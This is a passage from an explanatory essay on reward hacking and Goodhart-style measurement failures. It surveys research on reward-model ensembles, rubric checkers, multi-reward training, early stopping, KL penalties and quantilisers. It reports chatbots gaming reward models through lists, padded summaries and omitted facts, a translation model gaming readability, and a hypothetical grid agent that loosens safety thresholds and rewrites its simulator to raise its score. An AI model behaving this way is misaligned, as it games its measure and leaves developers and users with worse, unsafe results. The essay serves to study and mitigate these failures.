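Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They used comparisons made by people, and they varied how different the five models were. In some ensembles, the models shared their early training on general text and differed only in the final stage. In others, each model had its own early training. On a task that involved summarising Reddit posts, the researchers measured how often the selected summary beat one from the original model:

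| Scored by | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models with shared early training | 87.3% |
| Five models with separate early training | 90.0% |

Five measures therefore helped more when their errors were less alike. But even the most varied ensembles shared some errors. Lists appeared in about 8% of the answers that people compared, but in roughly half of the answers from a chatbot trained against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which gave the model fewer chances to be wrong.

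In these cases the five models agreed, so a penalty for disagreement could not help. Eisenstein and colleagues think that training pushed the answers so far from anything in the reward models' data that all five made the same error. Their results also give less support to using the lowest score, because the differences between rules were generally small and averaging was usually the best or close to it.

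Later work has produced ensembles that are more varied and need less computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some designs in which the reward models share most of their parts and others that merge several models into one. However, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) again notes that varied ensembles do not remove failures that every member shares.

### Checklists for long answers

Developers increasingly train chatbots with a **rubric**, a checklist of weighted criteria written for each question. Another language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. A medical rubric might give marks for naming the likely illness, mentioning side effects and saying when to see a doctor.

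Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a chatbot on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong checker to score its answers against a set of criteria. Three leading models then judged the same answers against the same criteria. At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share of the checker's newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected. With the weak checker, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

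The checkers' most common error was to give full credit when a criterion asked for two things and the answer contained only one. The strong checker made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. On a separate medical test, the chatbot with the weak checker reached its best result at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the chatbot with the strong checker was still improving at the end.

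Even with the strong checker, judges who compared the answers without a rubric preferred the chatbot from before training, although judges who used the rubric preferred the trained one. Training had made its answers more complete, which the criteria rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. A long checklist can still leave out most of what makes an answer good if nearly all its items are about whether the answer mentions something.

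An answer can also make up for failing an essential criterion by meeting several easy ones. Suppose the correct dose of a drug earns four marks and six minor criteria earn one each. An answer that gives the wrong dose but meets all the minor criteria scores 6 out of 10, while one that gives the right dose and meets one minor criterion scores 5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines this problem and groups related criteria so that an answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. Each group then works like a minimum standard within a weighted sum.

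Other researchers change the checklist itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so the chatbot cannot keep adapting to a fixed list.

### Rewards for different qualities

Some developers reward several qualities. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026), which describes training a text-to-speech program, reports that training with a single reward often raised that reward's score but made other qualities worse. The developers therefore used several rewards, either combining them in a weighted sum or assigning each piece of text at random to one of them.

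A basket that adds rewards together can be much less balanced than its weights suggest. Suppose a translation program earns one reward for accuracy and another for readability, with equal weights. Across its attempts, the standard deviation is 1 for the accuracy reward and 10 for the readability reward. If the two are independent, the total has a correlation of 0.995 with readability but only 0.10 with accuracy, so the program learns almost nothing about accuracy.

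*MO-GRPO* (2025) found this failure in real training. A translation model learned to raise its readability score regardless of whether the translation matched the original. Rescaling the rewards to have equal variance largely fixed the problem. In the example, this rescaling would give each reward a correlation of 0.71 with the total.

Some rewards are easier to earn than others, even when they are all on the same scale. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that fixed weights steer a model towards whichever reward is easiest. Their method moves weight during training towards rewards that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving. It gave better and more balanced results than fixed weights on tasks that included reasoning and writing with citations. But if a reward lags because its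 measure is faulty, the method will push the model harder to satisfy that measure.

### Why some baskets did better than others

| Basket | Main weaknesses | Evidence that it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's scorecard | Supervisors' discretion over the weights | None |
| Medicare's MIPS | Self-chosen measures and cheap components | Weak and inconsistent |
| US News ranking | False data, and components that could rise without better teaching | It limited the effect of each false figure |
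| Doing Business | Altered data, and rules measured instead of practice | Unclear |
| Reward-model ensembles | Shared errors | Strong, but the remedy is partial |
| Rubrics | Lenient checking, easy criteria and missing qualities | Depends on the checker and the criteria |
| Several rewards at once | The most variable or easiest reward dominates | Good, once developers adjust the balance |

In the clearest successes, and in the dairy indices, the designers controlled both the measures and the weights. The chatbots and bulls being scored had no control over which measures were used. Doctors in MIPS could choose their measures, and the bank's supervisors could change the weights after seeing the results. Removing such choices takes little effort compared with finding new measures, though it also prevents a supervisor from making a fair exception.

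Falsified data calls for audits, whether there is one measure or several. Errors that the measures share are harder to deal with, because the measures agree and nothing looks wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues found the lists and the overlong summaries without using the basket, by reading the answers and comparing them with ones that people had preferred.

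## Limiting the pressure instead of adding measures

Eisenstein and colleagues read the chatbots' answers and found faults that all five reward models had missed. A developer who sees such faults could add a sixth model or train the chatbot less. Training less is one of the remedies that keep the measure but change how people use it. Whether several measures are worth using depends partly on how well these remedies work.

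### Stopping early

To stop early, someone has to track the goal separately and stop pushing the measure when those results get worse. An education ministry could give a random sample of children an extra reading test each term, and stop raising the bonus for ordinary test scores once the extra results start to fall. This works only if nobody's pay depends on the extra test, which is hard to guarantee. For example, Manheim describes a British phonics check that researchers had validated for finding young children at risk of reading difficulties, but that officials soon used to judge teachers and schools.

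True quality can recover after it first falls, so the first fall is not always the right place to stop. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study chatbots that write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. They state a theorem that average true quality has at most one turning point as the number of answers grows, so once it has risen and started to fall, it keeps falling. As stated, the theorem is too broad. For example, if the good answers are those that score between the median and the 80th percentile, plus the top 1%, a single answer is good 31% of the time. The highest-scoring of three answers is good 42% of the time, the highest of 15 only 18%, and the highest of 100 63%.

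The conclusion does hold if quality rises with the score up to some point and then falls, which is how people usually picture overoptimisation. A developer can then find the best stopping point from a single sample of answers whose true quality is known, as Khalaf and colleagues do.

*Better Call Reward* proposes a different warning sign, the correlation between the measure and the goal over recent training steps. A value near 1 is healthy, and a drift towards zero or below suggests overoptimisation. This sign could cause false alarms. In the ministry's contest with bell-curve errors, the correlation among the very top schemes was only about 0.2, yet the winner's true benefit kept growing as the search widened. Watching the level of the goal itself is safer.

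Sometimes nobody can check the goal along the way, but somebody can say how far the measure might differ from it. Karwowski and colleagues designed a stopping rule for this case. It treats the measure and the goal as directions on a graph, as in the example of a school that divides 12 hours between reading and writing. If θ is the largest angle that could separate them, the school should stop when

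rise in the measure per unit of distance < sin θ × steepest possible rise

An hour of reading adds 3 marks to the school's score and an hour of writing adds 1, so the score can rise by at most √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, per unit of distance. It rises at this rate until the timetable is full. After that, replacing writing with reading raises it by only 1.4 per unit. If the angle could be as large as 53 degrees, this is below the threshold of 2.5, so the school stops with learning at 18 instead of letting it fall to 12. If the angle is at most 15 degrees, the threshold is 0.8 and the school keeps replacing writing with reading.

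The rule can stop the school too early. If the ministry allows for 53 degrees and the true angle is 15, the school stops with learning at 33, although continuing would have raised it to 36. In the artificial worlds that Karwowski and colleagues tested, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. It can even do worse than not stopping at all, because it guards against a fall in any goal within the allowed angle, and the actual goal may still be improving when the school stops. If the ministry underestimates the angle, the rule no longer guarantees that learning won't fall.

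In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy explain why some pressure can be better than none even when full pressure would be disastrous. They imagine an AI agent that manages an electricity grid's software and is scored on outages and simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a very capable agent could raise its score by loosening the safety thresholds and rewriting the simulator, which would risk a huge blackout. An incapable agent could do little harm.

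Under their conditions, no one could safely maximise a fixed measure of outcomes unless it contained an impractical amount of information about what people want. But however little information is available, there is a measure for which limited optimisation does better than none. They call this result Goldilocks' Law. They assume that knowing the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, doesn't help predict the value of any other. They prove that a right amount of pressure exists but don't provide a way to find it.

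A fixed target is a cruder way to limit the pressure, because the reward ends at a set number even when further improvement would be useful. Manheim gives the example of climate agreements under which countries had no reason to cut emissions beyond their targets, and suggests a tax on emissions might have worked better.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Chatbot developers often subtract a penalty for departing from the original chatbot's behaviour. Training then maximises

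score − β × departure

Here β sets the size of the penalty, and the departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new answers and the original ones. A reward model is most reliable on answers like those people have already judged, so staying near them limits extremal failure. A ministry could similarly limit how many hours a school may move between subjects each year.

This protection can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one answer in a trillion triggers a scoring error that adds a million points. A chatbot that learns to give such an answer once in 100,000 replies raises its average score by 10 points. The divergence is only about 0.00015, because nearly all its replies are unchanged. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 points would require a divergence of at least 50.

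Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small divergence, while its answers remain about as good as before. They also prove that relaxing the penalty lets quality rise without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. They then checked whether a real reward model could be exploited in the first way. A chatbot that gave the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03, too little to offset the penalty. Even so, they conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

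Capping the score of each answer closes the loophole, but capping only the average would not. With a cap of 20 per answer, the one reply in 100,000 adds at most 0.0002 to the average.

The penalty also discourages answers that are unusual because they are better. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a single reward model needed a penalty so large that the answers became noticeably worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries to reduce this problem with pessimistic scoring, which lowers an answer's score when there is little evidence about it. With this method, accuracy on school-level maths problems kept rising as the model compared more answers, whereas with ordinary scoring it rose and then fell.

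### Choosing at random among good options

Someone who distrusts the highest score can choose at random among several high ones. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a system called a **quantiliser**, which starts from a collection of ordinary options, such as actions a person might take, keeps the top 10% by score and picks one at random.

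The ministry's contest among 10,000 reading schemes shows the advantages and drawbacks of this approach. The table gives the average true benefit of the chosen scheme, first when every result is accurate and then when one in a thousand contains a large typing error.

| Rule | All results accurate | Rare typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Random draw from the top 0.1% | 3.4 | 0.5 |
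| Random draw from the top 1% | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Random draw from the top 10% | 1.8 | 1.7 |

If the results are accurate, a draw from the top 10% gives up more than half of the possible benefit. Typing errors have little effect on this draw, because only about ten of its 1,000 schemes contain them. The top 0.1% contains just ten schemes, most of which are there because of typing errors. To choose the right cut-off, the ministry needs a rough idea of how common the errors are.

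Taylor also proved a limit on the expected harm, summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Drawing at random from the top 10% makes no option more than ten times as likely as it was in the original collection, so the expected harm is at most ten times as large. Suppose one option in 1,000 causes £1 million of damage, so that a random draw from the whole collection has an expected loss of £1,000. Even if every harmful option scores in the top 10%, the expected loss is then £10,000. For the top 1% the limit is £100,000, while someone who always takes the highest-scoring option could lose £1 million every time.

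Quantilisers do poorly when choices repeat. If a disaster requires three unusual choices in a row and each becomes ten times as likely, the disaster can become 1,000 times as likely. The limit also depends on the quality of the original collection. If publishers could enter as many schemes as they liked, they could fill the top 10% with schemes tailored to the test.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much the measure can undervalue an option. Without that limit, copying ordinary behaviour is safer. Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated games. In one, a robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored on how far it leaned, and the program that maximised this score leaned over and fell.

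In all three games, the quantilisers, which learnt from the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better at the real task than the programs that maximised the score. But in two games they did somewhat worse than a program that imitated all the demonstrations, and in the hopping game only the quantiliser that learnt from the top 1% did clearly better than that program. Most of the protection therefore seems to have come from imitating people.

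A softer version gives every option some chance of being chosen, and a higher score raises that chance. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, using a simulated robot whose control program proposed 75 movements at a time. A checker scored each movement for safety and progress, using predictions that contained deliberate errors. Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8% of its tasks safely. With one type of error, it completed 48.7% when it took the highest score and 53.0% under the best of the softer rules. A very soft rule lost most of the gain. Chance may explain part of the improvement, because each figure comes from 600 runs and the researchers compared several settings.

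The checker's total combined two measures, so Khattar and colleagues could also test changes to how it combined them. In tasks that involved people's safety, safe completion had fallen from 82% to 70% as the number of proposed movements grew from 30 to 75. With new weights on safety and progress, it rose from 80% to 86%. But across all the tasks set aside for testing, the new weights barely helped with that type of error and made results worse with another. They also tried a minimum standard for safety, considering only movements that the checker predicted to be safe. In a test with errors in the predicted positions of objects, the number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 to 161 as the number of proposals grew from 5 to 75.

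### Making the measure harder to aim at

All these remedies require whoever applies the pressure to hold back. A ministry cannot make schools hold back, but it can make its measure harder to game. Random audits do this by making cheating risky. Suppose altering answer sheets earns a teacher £1,000 and getting caught costs £20,000. If an audit always detects cheating, a teacher who cares only about money will stop once audits cover more than one classroom in 20. If an audit detects cheating only half the time, audits must cover more than one classroom in 10.

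A publisher gains little from an old test paper if the questions change every year, because the new questions are secret. Manheim thinks hidden measures work best when people understand the goal and each measure is used only once. People who don't understand the goal don't know what to work on, and if a hidden measure stays in use, they gradually infer it from who gets rewarded or bribe someone to reveal it.

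The ministry can also announce the possible measures and choose among them at random. Suppose a test can use any of 20 question formats, and the ministry draws one after teaching ends. A drill that adds ten marks in one format then adds half a mark on average, while better reading helps in every format.

Choosing the measure at random does less to prevent neglect. Suppose an hour of teaching adds 3 marks in reading or 2 in speaking, and a coin toss will decide which score counts. A school that wants the highest expected score still spends every hour on reading. If it must reach 10 marks in whichever subject the coin picks, it has to teach both, and the ministry needs to run only one test.

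Officials can also choose the measure after seeing the results, which lets them discard any score that someone has clearly gamed. But it also lets them favour anyone they like, as the bank's supervisors could when they changed the weights on their scorecard. Manheim suggests allowing officials only to drop or reweight measures from a list published beforehand, and giving the decision to an uninvolved third party.

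These methods make rewards less predictable, and two teachers who did equally good work may receive different bonuses. Manheim expects this to weaken motivation and trust, though he offers no measurements of either effect. He considers fairness especially important when a public authority runs the scheme.

Manheim recommends imagining how people would game a measure before adopting it. Designers can take this too far by writing a rule against every trick. Counting classroom hours may discourage teachers from planning lessons, but also requiring a set number of planning hours would stop them from deciding what their pupils need.

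### Using judgement

A person who knows the work can notice things that no formula includes. Manheim gives the example of programmers rating their colleagues' work. Counting finished features rewards fast, careless code, but colleagues who have to maintain that code will mark it down.

Assessors' judgements can also differ from actual performance. People can flatter their assessors or try to look busy, and assessments take time away from other work. Colleagues who compete for a fixed pool of bonuses have a reason to mark each other down. Assessors can also have favourites, as the bank's branch managers complained.

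One compromise is to keep measuring performance but stop basing pay on the results. Manheim suggests that a firm could use its performance figures to find people who are doing well and ask them to help those who are struggling. In some jobs it may be best to measure very little. He cites research by Imran Rasul and colleagues, including a study of Nigeria's civil service, in which giving officials autonomy worked better than monitoring them closely.

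### Slower rewards and faster corrections

Basing rewards on a longer period makes some kinds of gaming less profitable. Chicago classrooms with cheating tended to show a large gain one year and little or none the next, so a bonus based on both years would have paid less for altered answer sheets. That bonus would also have depended partly on the next teacher's work. Manheim adds that delayed rewards, such as year-end bonuses, may motivate people less than immediate feedback.

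In financial markets, a trader can profit from being a tiny fraction of a second faster than others, even if that speed helps nobody else. In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, for example one every tenth of a second. Everyone would have to wait briefly to trade, but traders whose orders arrived within the same interval would compete on price instead of speed.

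The alternative is to keep feedback fast and correct the measure sooner. Manheim recommends setting a date for reviewing every measure, along with warning signs that trigger an earlier review. A firm that rewards sales could watch repeat purchases, which fall if its staff pressure customers into buying things they don't want. Faster feedback calls for earlier review dates. But frequent revision can discourage good results, because schools have a reason to hold back if the ministry raises its standards whenever they do well.

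### Which remedy for which failure?

| Remedy | Chance error | Omission | Gaming | Fast loops | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basket of measures | Helps if errors are independent | Helps for whatever it adds | Helps if the measures have different weaknesses | No help | Complexity and disputed weights |
| Stopping early | Helps with very large errors | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Helps if checks keep up | Lost gains, and a check on the goal |
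| Staying close to familiar behaviour | Can fail with very large errors | Limits the loss | Limits unusual tricks | Slows the drift | Fewer new and better options |
| Random draw from the top options | Helps with very large errors | Limits the loss | Helps if nobody can fill the pool | Gets weaker with repetition | Lost gains |
| Audits and hidden or random measures | Little help | Little help | Helps | Little help | Less fairness and predictability |
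| Judgement | Depends on the assessor | Helps if the assessor notices | Replaces one kind with another | Usually too slow | Bias and time |
| Slower rewards | Helps by averaging out luck | Helps if the loss shows up in time | Helps if the gains are short-lived | Helps | Weaker motivation |
| Faster correction | Little help | Helps once someone notices | Helps until people adapt | Helps | Repeated reviews |

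Only a basket of measures or an assessor's judgement gives a school a direct reason to teach something that the original measure left out. Most of the other remedies limit how much of that teaching the school gives up. They can also use measures that are too crude to base rewards on. For example, a ministry that cannot test writing well enough to pay teachers for it could still sample children's writing once a year and reduce the bonus for reading scores if the writing gets worse.
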